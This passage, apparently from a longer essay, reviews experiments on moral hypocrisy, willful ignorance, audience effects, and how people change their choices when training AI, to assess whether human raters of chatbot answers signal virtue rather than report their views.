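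Someone who cares about the other person should click to reveal the hidden payoffs. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the original participants chose without clicking. Selfish people have no reason to click, so Dana and colleagues compared these choices with those of people who could see all the payoffs from the start, and found that the second group was significantly more generous. It seems that some people will give up a dollar when they know it helps, but would rather not know. Dana and colleagues concluded that many apparently fair people mainly dislike appearing unfair, whether to others or to themselves.

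This result has a much better replication record than the coin experiments. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, avoided the information. A larger meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), covered 6,531 participants and found that 40% did. Being able to remain ignorant reduced the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. For example, if 60 out of 100 people were generous when they knew the consequences, about 44 would be generous when they could avoid finding out.

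Researchers have also found willful ignorance in double-blind experiments, where the experimenters cannot tell who made which choice, so fear of their disapproval is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Vu and colleagues found evidence that people want an excuse to keep thinking well of themselves. A rater could use the same kind of excuse by approving a kind-sounding answer about a medicine without checking whether it would harm the patient.

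Some of this ignorance is probably accidental. Grossman and Hua note that inattention may explain a sizable part of it. The rate of ignorance varied from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies. In one experiment, far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to see the payoffs, and fewer still when the default was to see them. Some studies, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect. A few people avoid the information because they are afraid they would use it to talk themselves out of acting generously.

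Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno studied how people excuse their own actions afterward. In their experiments, published in 2007 and 2008, participants chose between a short, easy task and a long, tedious one, knowing that someone else would have to do the other. Those who took the easy task judged their choice fairer than other participants did after watching a stranger make the same choice. People were similarly lenient toward members of their own group, even when the researchers had just created the groups.

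Participants stopped judging themselves more leniently than others when they had to remember a string of digits while making their judgment. This suggests that people at first judged their own selfishness as harshly as a stranger's, and that excusing themselves took mental effort. Raters mostly judge what other people have done or want to do, so a chatbot trained on their ratings might learn a stricter standard than the one they apply to themselves.

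### Saying what one would do

Most moral questions that researchers ask are hypothetical, as are many of the prompts that raters see. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested how well people's answers match their actions. The researchers gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another person was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 canceled it. They could then multiply the money they had left by up to ten. After each decision, they watched a video of the other person's hand. The videos were actually prerecorded, and the researchers excluded people who seriously doubted that the shocks were real.

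These participants kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the experiment, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% had predicted that people would keep less money when the shocks were real.

A follow-up experiment makes lying an unlikely explanation for most of this gap. Fifteen people went through almost the whole procedure, including meeting the other person and feeling a sample shock, but they knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. If people had promised to spend their money mainly to look good, these 15 had the same reason to do so. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that a short description leaves people relying on the rule against harming others because they can't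 picture the temptation well enough. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* similarly cites psychological research showing that calm people are bad at predicting what they will want when they are emotional. However, these groups were small, and the people with real money made 20 separate decisions instead of one, which may have made it easier to keep a little each time.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a choice from which participants had nothing to gain. A machine would supposedly give five mice a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse. Among 192 students who faced real mice, 16% refused to press the button. Among 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they would refuse. (No mouse received a shock.)

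Bostyn and colleagues speculate that people may signal virtue more in hypothetical answers than in real behavior. This would fit the finding that people trust those who refuse to sacrifice one person for several. But the students who decided about real mice had an audience to signal to, since an experimenter stayed in the room, and they still refused less often than students did in hypothetical answers. The researchers' other suggestion, that people misjudge situations they have never experienced, doesn't have this problem.

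The students' answers to ten standard moral dilemmas did not predict what they did with the real mice. Later studies have found hypothetical answers somewhat more informative. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes experiments in which 794 people decided whether two volunteers should receive a painful shock or a third should instead. This time the shocks were real, and people's earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "very modest". Some participants gave reasons that the standard dilemmas don't capture, for example that two people in pain at least have each other. When participants had to choose again, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally.

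In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people decide which of other participants' $1 bonuses an imaginary trolley should destroy. Their answers to hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier helped predict their choices. However, the person deciding always kept their own bonus, so the study did not test whether people keep to their stated principles when they would lose something by it.

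### The car people approve of but won't buy

What people say is moral can also differ from what they do when nobody is hiding anything. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys about self-driving cars that might have to choose whom to save. In one, 76% of participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy different cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. The typical rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers.

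Somebody who only wanted to impress the researchers would have claimed to want the self-sacrificing car. These participants said that they approved of it but would rather buy the other one. Those answers can be consistent, just as a fisherman can want everyone to catch less without wanting to be the only one who does. But such a person should welcome a law that applies to everyone, and participants were reluctant to have the government require self-sacrificing cars, so some of them apparently wanted other people to make the sacrifice.

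The wording of a question can produce a similar gap. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered written dilemmas. Some judged whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. Their closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable. Raters usually judge whether something is acceptable, so a difference between their ratings and how they act is weak evidence of signaling.

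### The case for hidden motives

Some theorists think people often don't know they are signaling. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that evolution favored self-deception because it helps people deceive others. Unlike a liar, someone who believes her own false story doesn't have to keep the truth in mind, keep her story straight or hide her nerves, so others are less likely to catch her.

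Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson apply this idea to everyday life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people pursue selfish goals but benefit from not being fully aware of them. They compare the conscious mind to a press secretary, who publicly gives good reasons for the president's decisions without necessarily knowing the real ones.

Hanson's blog posts, which a reader has collected as *Our Motives*, include claims such as "Charity isn't about Helping" and "Politics isn't about Policy". He means that the purpose people usually give for an activity explains less of their behavior than another purpose does. A donor may really want to help, but if this were her main motive, Simler and Hanson would expect her to compare charities and give as much in secret as in public. They point out that few donors do much research and that people give more when others are watching.

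The theory's weak point is that people's accounts of their own motives can't test it. Simler and Hanson would expect a donor to say she gives to help whether or not that was true, and if she admits to vanity, they can count that as support. Critics can fairly ask what answer would count against the theory.

A fair test has to look for behavior that the two motives would affect differently. The experiments on willful ignorance do this fairly well, because a person who wants to help should click the button, while a person who wants to feel fair may prefer not to. Valdesolo and DeSteno's memory task also does this well. If people had thought their own behavior was fair, distracting them should not have made them harsher on themselves. But even these tests depend on ruling out more ordinary explanations. A participant who doesn't click may not have been paying attention, and a donor who doesn't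 compare charities may be short of time.

### Four raters who choose the same answer

Suppose a chatbot user asks whether he should return $20 that a cashier gave him by mistake. Answer A says he should, and answer B says most people wouldn't bother. Four raters choose A, although each kept a cashier's extra $20 last month.

The first woman's statement is a *deliberate misreport*, meaning that she knows it differs from her private view. She thinks keeping the money is fine and would tell her sister so, but she doesn't want the company to have a record of that view.

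The second has an *internalized reputation concern*. She grew up in a family that praised honesty and made a fuss over small thefts, and choosing B makes her feel as if her mother were reading over her shoulder. She would choose A even if she were sure nobody would ever see her answer.

The third rater's problem is *self-deception*, which means sincerely believing a flattering account of one's own motives or values. She thinks of herself as someone who always gives money back. If someone reminded her of last month, she would say the store overcharges its customers anyway.

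The fourth suffers from weakness of will. She believes people should return the money and believed it last month too, but she didn't return it because she was tired and the store was a long walk away. Her rating accurately reflects her values, even though her behavior fell short of them. A developer who "corrected" her answer to match her behavior would train the chatbot on her lapses.

Batson's experiments probably included some people who deceived themselves and others who were weak-willed or simply selfish. In the first experiment, most participants took the better task and almost none of them called that moral, which fits weakness of will or selfishness better than self-deception. Those who flipped the coin and then ignored the result thought better of themselves than those who never flipped, which is hard to explain by weakness of will alone. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) concludes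 that people need self-deception to get the full benefit of hypocrisy, because without it they can't appear moral to themselves.

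## How much being watched changes moral judgment and behavior

Promising people anonymity should reduce deliberate misreports but not internalized concerns about reputation. Comparing what people do in public and in private is therefore one way to find out how much signaling would remain when people are promised anonymity. Researchers have made this comparison many times for generosity, but much less often for moral judgment.

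### The average effect of an audience

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers, covering 788,164 people. Most of the studies randomly assigned some people to be observed and recorded how much people gave, volunteered or cooperated. Observed people were more generous on average, with a correlation of r = 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175).

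A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose 100 people decide in private whether to donate, another 100 decide in front of others, and half of the 200 donate. A correlation of 0.141 then means about 43 donors in the private group and 57 in the public one. The audience adds about 14 donors per 100 people, and most people do the same thing either way.

The effect of being watched varies widely between studies. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.179, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, an audience would make people less generous in about one setting in five. One of the studies they cite found such a decrease in Morocco, where religious norms discourage people from showing off their charity.

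Some of this variation depends on who is watching and what is at stake:

| Condition | r | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is really watching, but people may feel watched | 0.100 | 49 |
| Other participants watch | 0.154 | 45 |
| An experimenter watches | 0.200 | 12 |
| Bystanders watch | 0.352 | 12 |
| The decision cannot affect how others respond | 0.119 | 110 |
| The decision can affect how others respond | 0.248 | 24 |
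| Single decision | 0.106 | 94 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.269 | 25 |
| Outside the laboratory | 0.077 | 35 |
| In the laboratory | 0.170 | 99 |

Passive observers, who only watched, had the largest effect. Bradley and colleagues had expected it to come from other participants, who can return a favor or punish a selfish player. In one study with passive observers, the observers stood directly behind people playing a game, so the intensity of the scrutiny may matter more than what the observer can do about it. The effect of an experimenter was twice as large as that of merely feeling watched, but with only 12 effects the difference could be due to chance.

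The other conditions are hard to separate. A laboratory game with several rounds, for example, often also lets players respond to what they have seen. When Bradley and colleagues analyzed all the significant conditions together, only repetition still predicted a larger effect. They attribute this to the chance to build a reputation with the same people over time. Someone who rates hundreds of answers alone may not have that chance.

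### Does hiding a person's name help?

Bradley and colleagues also sorted the studies by what an observer could find out. In *perceived* observation, something makes participants feel watched, but nobody learns anything about them (r = 0.100). In *pseudo-observation*, someone sees what participants do but knows them only by an ID number (r = 0.167). In *overt* observation, others see what participants do and who they are, as in a game that displayed each player's name, photograph and contribution (r = 0.172).

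The differences among the three were not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that replacing a name with a number barely weakens the effect of being seen. But the estimate for ID numbers is based on only 20 effects and has a confidence interval of 0.081 to 0.252, so names could still matter a fair amount.

The best-known way to make people feel watched is to show them a picture of eyes. In early experiments, people gave more in an anonymous game when eyes appeared on the screen. But in 2016, Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses that found no overall effect of such images on generosity. Bradley and colleagues' figure of 0.100 for perceived observation doesn't contradict this, because it also covers other methods, such as sentence-completion tasks that put people in a public or private frame of mind. It also includes some studies of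 eye images that Northover and colleagues left out.

People can apparently tell a picture of eyes from a real observer. This is reassuring if we hope that privacy brings out people's real views, but it doesn't show that they stop caring about their reputation when they are alone, because someone who already behaves as if watched has no reason to change when the picture goes up.

An audience may also affect some people much more than others. *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 102 people in South Korea learned by trial and error which of two images won points more often. Sometimes they earned points for themselves and sometimes for the next participant. Before the second of three rounds, the researchers told about half of them that another participant would watch their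 screen, although nobody did.

People who initially learned faster for themselves than for others got better at learning for others when they thought someone was watching. Those who already learned at least as fast for others did not change significantly, but only 17 of them were in the observed group, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. If the pattern is general, being watched makes selfish people act more like generous ones. Observed raters might then agree with one another more than their private views do.

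### From giving money to passing judgment

Bradley and colleagues expected an audience to affect what people say they would do more than what they actually do, because saying is easier than doing. But the correlation was 0.081 for subjective measures such as stated intentions, compared with 0.146 for objective measures of behavior. Only 10 effects concerned subjective measures, and the true correlation for these measures could be zero. Because this evidence is limited and concerns generosity rather than moral judgment, the case that an audience changes moral judgments rests mostly on individual studies.

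Some of these studies look at punishment, which expresses a judgment but also requires a sacrifice. Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien reported in 2007 that people spent more money punishing a stranger's selfishness when others would know about it, even if only the experimenter would. The wrongdoing was the same either way, so the audience must have caused the extra punishment. People may have wanted to look trustworthy or to be seen taking the right side, or they may have thought the experimenter expected them to punish.

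Qu, Météreau and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms at play when weighing concerns for extrinsic rewards, moral values*, studied how men in a brain scanner chose between money and their values. In some offers, they could give up €1 to €8 of their own money so that a charity for the homeless received €4 to €32. In other offers, they could earn €1 to €8 by letting an organization they disliked receive €4 to €32. Each man made 256 decisions, half in private and half in public.

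The men accepted the offers to help the charity 66% of the time in public and 60% in private. They turned down the offers that paid them but benefited the disliked organization 69% of the time in public and 62% in private. The amount the organization would receive influenced their choices more in public, while the influence of their own gain or loss did not change significantly. They seem to have given more weight to the moral side of the decision when someone was watching, rather than caring less about money. On the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, each shift is roughly 0.3.

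The shift is sizable, but the sample was small. Qu and colleagues recruited 24 men, and the comparison uses 17 of them. They excluded two for technical problems and five who always made the same choice for at least one of the organizations. An audience had little chance to sway those five, so leaving them out probably makes the average effect look larger. The public condition was also unusually intense. The men had met the observer beforehand, saw a picture of eyes during each decision, and knew they would have to declare one of their choices in front of a video camera.

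Participants in studies of moral dilemmas only give an opinion, which is closer to what raters do. Minwoo Lee, Sunhae Sul and Hackjin Kim reported in 2018 that people who answered trolley-type dilemmas in front of observers were more likely to refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. The effect was strongest when the sacrifice involved direct physical harm. Observed participants also took longer to decide and were less confident in their answers, which suggests that they were doing more than reporting a view they already held.

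Refusing to cause harm in a moral dilemma makes people look warmer but less competent, so it should not always make the best impression. In the first three of seven studies in *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018), participants correctly predicted how their answers to dilemmas would affect others' ratings of their warmth and competence. In the next three, participants shifted their public answers, but not their private ones, toward whichever trait the situation favored.

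These studies provide the evidence about speakers that premise 1 lacked. People know how their moral judgments make them look, and they adjust those judgments to suit the situation. But in Moss and colleagues' experiments, just announcing that someone would evaluate the answers had no effect. Perhaps people can tailor their answers only when they know which trait will impress the audience.

Rom and Conway's results also complicate premise 3, because they imply that the shift would have a consistent direction only if most raters agreed on what the company admires.

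### Outrage when nobody is watching

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that anonymity isn't enough to remove signaling. Working out whether anyone is watching takes effort, and people who visibly calculate before doing the right thing make a bad impression. People can therefore benefit from assuming by default that their reputation is at stake. Jordan and Rand call this a reputation heuristic, and they predict that people will sometimes apply it even when they really are anonymous.

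Testing this is difficult because anger in private may have nothing to do with signaling. Jordan and Rand therefore repeated the earlier comparison between people who could help someone directly and people who could not, this time with anonymous participants. If outrage depends on how useful punishing would be as a signal, people should feel or report less of it when they can help directly.

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged a player who had 30 cents and refused to give half of it to someone else. They rated from 0 to 100 how angry they were, how much the player deserved punishment and how morally bad the player was. Some participants only made these ratings, while others also had 30 cents of their own to share with a different person. In further experiments, participants could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents away from the selfish player.

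| | No chance to help | Chance to help | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outrage, anonymous | 35.2 | 30.2 | 8,440 |
| Paid to punish, anonymous | 32% | 27% | 6,076 |
| Paid to punish, future partner would see | 39% | 30% | 3,422 |

In the anonymous experiments, the chance to help lowered both outrage and punishment, even though nobody who saw the participants' choices could reward them later. The chance to condemn someone did not make people less likely to help, so having two tasks instead of one doesn't explain the drop.

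Some participants may not have understood that they were anonymous. In one experiment, only 58% correctly answered that no other player could influence their payment. Jordan and Rand thought the wording of the question had implied that another player could. They improved the wording in a later experiment, and 83% answered correctly. In both experiments, the effect on outrage remained among participants who answered correctly.

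A more serious problem is that a chance to help could affect outrage for reasons unrelated to reputation. Someone who has just kept her own 30 cents may sympathize with another person who did the same, or may feel hypocritical about condemning him. To check this, Jordan and Rand invited the participants in one experiment back about two weeks later and gave all of them a chance to help. They used this decision to estimate who would have helped the first time. The earlier chance to help had lowered anger even among those who now chose to help, though less than among those who didn't. For punishment, the effect among helpers was too small to distinguish from random variation.

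Sympathy and fear of hypocrisy probably explain part of the result, but not all of it. It is still possible that those who helped felt they had done their part, while those who didn't help felt unable to criticize. Together these reactions could produce much the same pattern as a reputation heuristic.

Jordan and Rand's more direct evidence about reputation comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. After participants rated their outrage, the researchers asked some of them how good punishing the player would make them look to others. Those with no chance to help expected punishing to make them look better, and people who expected this also reported more outrage. These beliefs statistically accounted for 61% of the effect of the chance to help on outrage, or about 3 points of a 5-point difference.

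That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers randomly assigned the chance to help but not the beliefs about reputation, which they measured after the outrage. The outrage could have caused those beliefs, since an angry person might conclude that others would admire her for punishing. Jordan and Rand acknowledge this and note that reversing the order of the questions would not have fully solved the problem, since people can feel outraged before anyone asks. A broader measure of how much people worry about their reputation accounted for only 9% of the effect, and even that might have been due to chance.

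It is also unclear whose opinion the participants had in mind. When asked afterwards how much they had cared about seeming like a good person, they gave average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of 3.4 for seeming good to themselves, 2.9 for seeming good to others and 2.7 for seeming good to the experimenters. The experimenters could see every response but couldn't connect it with a name. Participants who mainly wanted to seem good to themselves would still have had that motive under any promise of anonymity.

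### Why careful thought might not help

Jordan and Rand also examined whether people who think more carefully are less prone to the heuristic. They used the Cognitive Reflection Task, a set of math puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 10 printers take 10 seconds to print 10 documents, how long do 50 printers take to print 50? The answer is 10 seconds, but many people say 50. They also looked at how well participants had understood the rules of the game.

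In the anonymous experiments, the chance to help clearly reduced punishment among people who did worse on these measures, but had no significant effect among those who did better. When a future partner would see the decision, the chance to help reduced punishment in both groups. These results are consistent with careful thinkers noticing that they were anonymous and deciding to save their money. However, a direct test of whether careful thought mattered more in the anonymous experiments was significant on only one of four measures.

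By contrast, careful thinkers' outrage was at least as sensitive to the chance to help as everyone else's, even though they were anonymous. Jordan and Rand suggest that people override the heuristic when following it would require a sacrifice, and expressing outrage required none. Rating a chatbot's answer as offensive doesn't require one either, so recruiting more thoughtful raters might do little to reduce this kind of signaling.

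The effect is small, however. Ratings typically vary by about 30 points from person to person, so a difference of 5 points is about 0.17 standard deviations. A study would need roughly 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so researchers running smaller experiments could easily conclude that private judgments don't shift. But the 5 points measure only how outrage responds to one cue about reputation, not how much of the remaining 30 points is signaling, which could be most of it or none.

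### Moral licensing with and without observers

Research on moral licensing gives a more optimistic picture of privacy. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave less well after doing something good, as when someone spends the day volunteering and then drops litter on the way home. The volunteer might feel that she has proved her decency to herself or to others, and only the second explanation requires an audience.

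*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations in a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Licensing was much stronger when participants were observed (0.65 standard deviations) than when they weren't (0.13). Correcting for journals' preference for publishing positive results lowered these figures to 0.51 and −0.01. With that correction, the data from unobserved participants were about nine times as likely if licensing doesn't occur in private as if it does.

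A reputation heuristic doesn't easily explain this. If people routinely acted as if someone were watching, those who had just done a good deed in private should also have relaxed afterwards. Jordan and Rand's own effect resembles licensing, because a chance to do good made people less eager to condemn. They argue that licensing can't be the whole explanation, because outrage also fell among people who had declined to help and so had earned no license.

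The contrast between public and private licensing is less certain than the size of the meta-analysis suggests. The estimate for explicitly observed participants comes from 11 effects and 546 people. The original researchers did not randomly assign observation across these experiments, so the observed and unobserved studies may differ in other ways. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence about private self-image inconclusive, partly because few of the experiments were designed to make people think about their self-image.

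An average effect of zero across many tasks could also hide a small effect on some of them, perhaps including expressing outrage at no cost. In both lines of research, being seen makes the effect larger. In Jordan and Rand's experiments, the chance to help lowered punishment by 9 percentage points when a future partner would see the decision and by 5 when nobody would. The two figures come from partly different experiments, but they suggest that anonymity removes much of the signaling, even if some remains.

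## How people answer when they know they are training an AI

An audience may affect people's generosity almost as much when ID numbers replace their names. But rating chatbot answers differs somewhat from deciding in front of others whether to give money away. Raters are making a product for a customer, who gives them instructions and can stop sending them work. They also know that a machine will learn from their ratings. Either fact could change how they rate, even if they don't care about looking good.

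### Who sees the answers

Many raters find their work through websites such as Prolific, where researchers see a participant's ID number instead of a name and can refuse to pay for careless work. Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people there to judge the safety of AI-generated images for *Just a strange pic* (2025). Contractors who work for one developer for longer are easier to recognize. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because their judgments often matched the researchers' own.

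The rater in the hiring example, who picks the answer that condemns the sexist manager, could therefore have several audiences in mind, such as the company that pays her, a researcher who may read her comments, or the strangers who will use the chatbot. She might also want to think well of herself.

Raters in the study by Wang and colleagues often considered how other people would react to an image. Asked how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, they expected others to see more harm, on average, than they saw themselves, although the size of the difference varied between demographic groups. One rater commented of a picture of a man covered in red paint that people would take the paint for blood if nobody explained it.

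If the raters took "others" to mean people like themselves, they overestimated on average how bothered others would be, because the typical rater was less bothered than raters typically expected. But some may have been thinking of children, or of groups that an image insulted.

Such expectations matter when a rater's job depends on agreeing with other raters. Suppose every rater privately gives an image a harm score of 1 out of 4 but expects the others to give it a 2. Anyone who wants to pass the quality check should answer 2. If they all do, the recorded score will be one that nobody believes, even though the raters agree perfectly. The scores would shift in a consistent direction, as premise 3 requires, but from fear of losing work rather than a wish to seem virtuous. Wang and colleagues did not test whether raters adjust their answers like this.

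### Pleasing the customer

Psychologists call it a demand effect when people change their behavior to give a researcher what the researcher seems to want. Raters can do the same for the company training the AI. This is easy to confuse with concern for reputation, since both involve pleasing somebody, but a rater who wants to be a good worker will sometimes answer differently from one who wants to seem like a good person.

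In the hiring example, both motives favor the answer that condemns the manager if the company's guidelines warn against discrimination. If the guidelines tell workers to ignore moral tone and choose the clearer answer, an obedient worker may pick the neutral one, while a worker afraid of looking sexist may still choose the condemnation.

Wang and colleagues report that the guidelines affected both which images raters flagged and the moral reasons they gave. This isn't necessarily a distortion, since developers want raters to follow their instructions and can rewrite them if the results are bad. Demand effects cause more trouble when raters have to guess what the developer wants. For example, raters who know they are working for an AI safety team might assume that the team hopes to find a lot of harm.

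### Paying to make an AI fair

The best evidence that people change their behavior when they know they are training an AI comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people reject offers below about 30% of the total.

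In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had Prolific users respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Each proposal offered the responder between $1 and $6. Half supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. On every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and a note that the offer would be used for training. The control group saw neither and was not told about training.

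In the first experiment, the 110 people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 people in the control group. The trainers could have been acting out of self-interest, since an AI that learned to make better offers would earn them more money later. The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would only face other people.

The table shows how much less often people accepted offers when training an AI, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

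| | Unfair offers ($1–$3) | Fair offers ($4–$6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: would face the AI themselves | 0.36 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Experiment 2: would face the AI themselves | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2: only others would face it | 0.69 | 0.29 |

People were at least as strict on others' behalf as on their own. The shifts are larger than the average effect of an audience on generosity, which is a little under 0.3 on the same scale. The fall in acceptance of fair offers in the second experiment seems to come from offers of $4, which some participants may have considered unfair.

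However, participants gave up very little money. The researchers paid them only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost them less than half a cent on average. Rejecting all the unfair offers would have cost about five cents. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might accept more unfair offers if the stakes were higher. The low stakes matter less for predicting how raters behave, because raters usually give up nothing by choosing one answer over another.

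*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same pattern, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. The researchers also invited people back to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had earlier trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers.

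### Teaching the AI or looking fair

Treiman and colleagues interpret their results mainly as norm-setting. The only way a responder can teach the AI that $2 is too little is to reject it. Someone who would normally take the money may therefore reject it when an AI is learning. On this reading, participants were showing what they wanted from the AI, which is useful for the developer to know.

They might also have rejected low offers to look principled. They knew the researchers were recording their choices for a purpose, and a webcam on the screen reminded them of it in every round. Rejecting a low offer also cost them almost nothing. The design can't rule this out, because only the people who knew about the training saw the webcam.

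The picture alone probably doesn't explain the result. Pictures of eyes have no clear effect on generosity, and *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* reports that players in an ultimatum game offered about as much, and accepted about as often, whether or not a real device was recording their gaze. But a webcam picture that reminds people why somebody is recording them might affect them more than an eye tracker does.

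In a later version of the experiment, the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would ever face the AI they trained. WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes the results as remarkably similar to the earlier ones. This is harder to explain as norm-setting, because people who rejected low offers to protect future players should have accepted more of them once there were no future players. Still, they may have imagined that the AI would be used somewhere else, or disliked the idea of an unfair AI.

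Neither explanation easily accounts for why participants kept rejecting low offers in the later session, when they had no AI to teach and the researchers had given them no new reason to want to look fair. Treiman and colleagues conclude that rejecting these offers had become a habit. Some participants may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, and people who come back for a second session may differ from those who don't.

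*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined whether people deliberate about what they are teaching. This time the AI would learn to respond to proposals, and some participants would later make proposals to it themselves. A calculating player should accept low offers, because she would earn more now and train the AI to accept low offers from her later. Across three experiments, participants instead rejected unfair offers, which the researchers took as a sign that participants were relying on intuition.

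That conclusion follows only if deliberate participants would try to earn as much as possible. A participant could think carefully and decide that she wants AI systems to refuse unfair deals. But if the researchers are right, the result fits Jordan and Rand's idea of a reputation heuristic, since people would be doing what usually wins approval without working out whether it will benefit them this time. Kool has similarly said that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" of their choices. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

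A better test would separately vary whether an AI learns from people's choices and whether anyone could trace those choices to them. If people are setting norms, the training should change their choices even when nobody can identify them. If they are protecting their reputations, the change should be larger when somebody can identify them. Treiman and colleagues varied only the training. Their experiments show that people behave differently when they train an AI, but not that they are signaling, so the results are at best suggestive evidence for premise 2.

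### One contributor among many

Unlike Treiman and colleagues' participants, real raters also each supply only a small part of the training data. Two experiments with students in Frankfurt examined what happens when people train an AI for strangers or share the training with others. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to split money with another. Each dictator made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points with a partner. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st choice for the pair. One of the 30 choices, picked at random, determined part of their pay, and the algorithm's choice determined another part.

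The second experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), varied how much of the algorithm's training data came from the dictator. The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish option when it would leave their partner with less. Each row covers about 30 dictators.

| What the dictator's choices trained | Selfish choices |
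|---|---|
| An algorithm for their own pair | 66% |
| An algorithm for their own pair and a future pair | 68% |
| The same, with a later bonus equal to half of the future dictator's payoff | 73% |
| The same, but the bonus might depend on the future partner's payoff instead | 48% |
| An algorithm for a different pair only | 69% |
| Half of the data for an algorithm that decided for two pairs | 80% |
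| 1% of the data for an algorithm for their own pair | 80% |

These results do not fit the idea that people readily sacrifice money to give an AI good values. Dictators who learned that their choices would also affect future strangers were no more generous than those who didn't. They became clearly more generous only when they might end up in the weaker position themselves. The researchers calculated that this change was larger than self-interest alone would predict.

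These results may differ from Treiman and colleagues' because the dictators had more money at stake. They were dividing several euros and earned about €13 on average, whereas rejecting an unfair offer cost Treiman and colleagues' participants a fraction of a cent. The studies also made different comparisons. All the dictators knew that they were training an algorithm, so the experiments can't show whether that knowledge made them more generous.

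Sharing the job of supplying training data made dictators more selfish, and sharing it with one person had about as large an effect as sharing it with 99. Klockmann and colleagues estimated how much weight dictators gave to a worse-off partner, where 0 means complete selfishness and 0.5 means caring equally about both players' money. The weight was 0.39 for dictators who supplied all the data and 0.25 for those who supplied 1%.

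This is some evidence against a simple reputation motive. The experimenters could see a selfish choice equally well whether it made up all of the data or 1% of it, so a dictator who only wanted to impress them would have behaved the same either way. But the dictators may have been protecting their opinion of themselves. People who supply 1% of the data can tell themselves that the algorithm would have turned out selfish anyway, much as people in other experiments avoid finding out whether they are hurting someone.

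Having little influence could have the opposite effect on raters. Dictators used their reduced responsibility to keep more money, but a rater loses nothing by condemning the sexist manager. If she thinks her one choice among thousands won't change the chatbot, she has less reason to consider what would help users and may pick whatever feels or looks right. Voters may face a similar temptation, since a single vote almost never decides an election.

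### Ratings without a settled preference

All these explanations assume that raters have a view they could report or misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no such view. If so, the main problem with preference data may be that much of it reflects no stable preference, and whether raters misreport their views is the wrong first question.

The argument builds on survey research from the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In other cases, people form a view on the spot that depends on the question's wording. For example, patients may react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues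 call this a constructed preference and think it still contains some information about what the person values.

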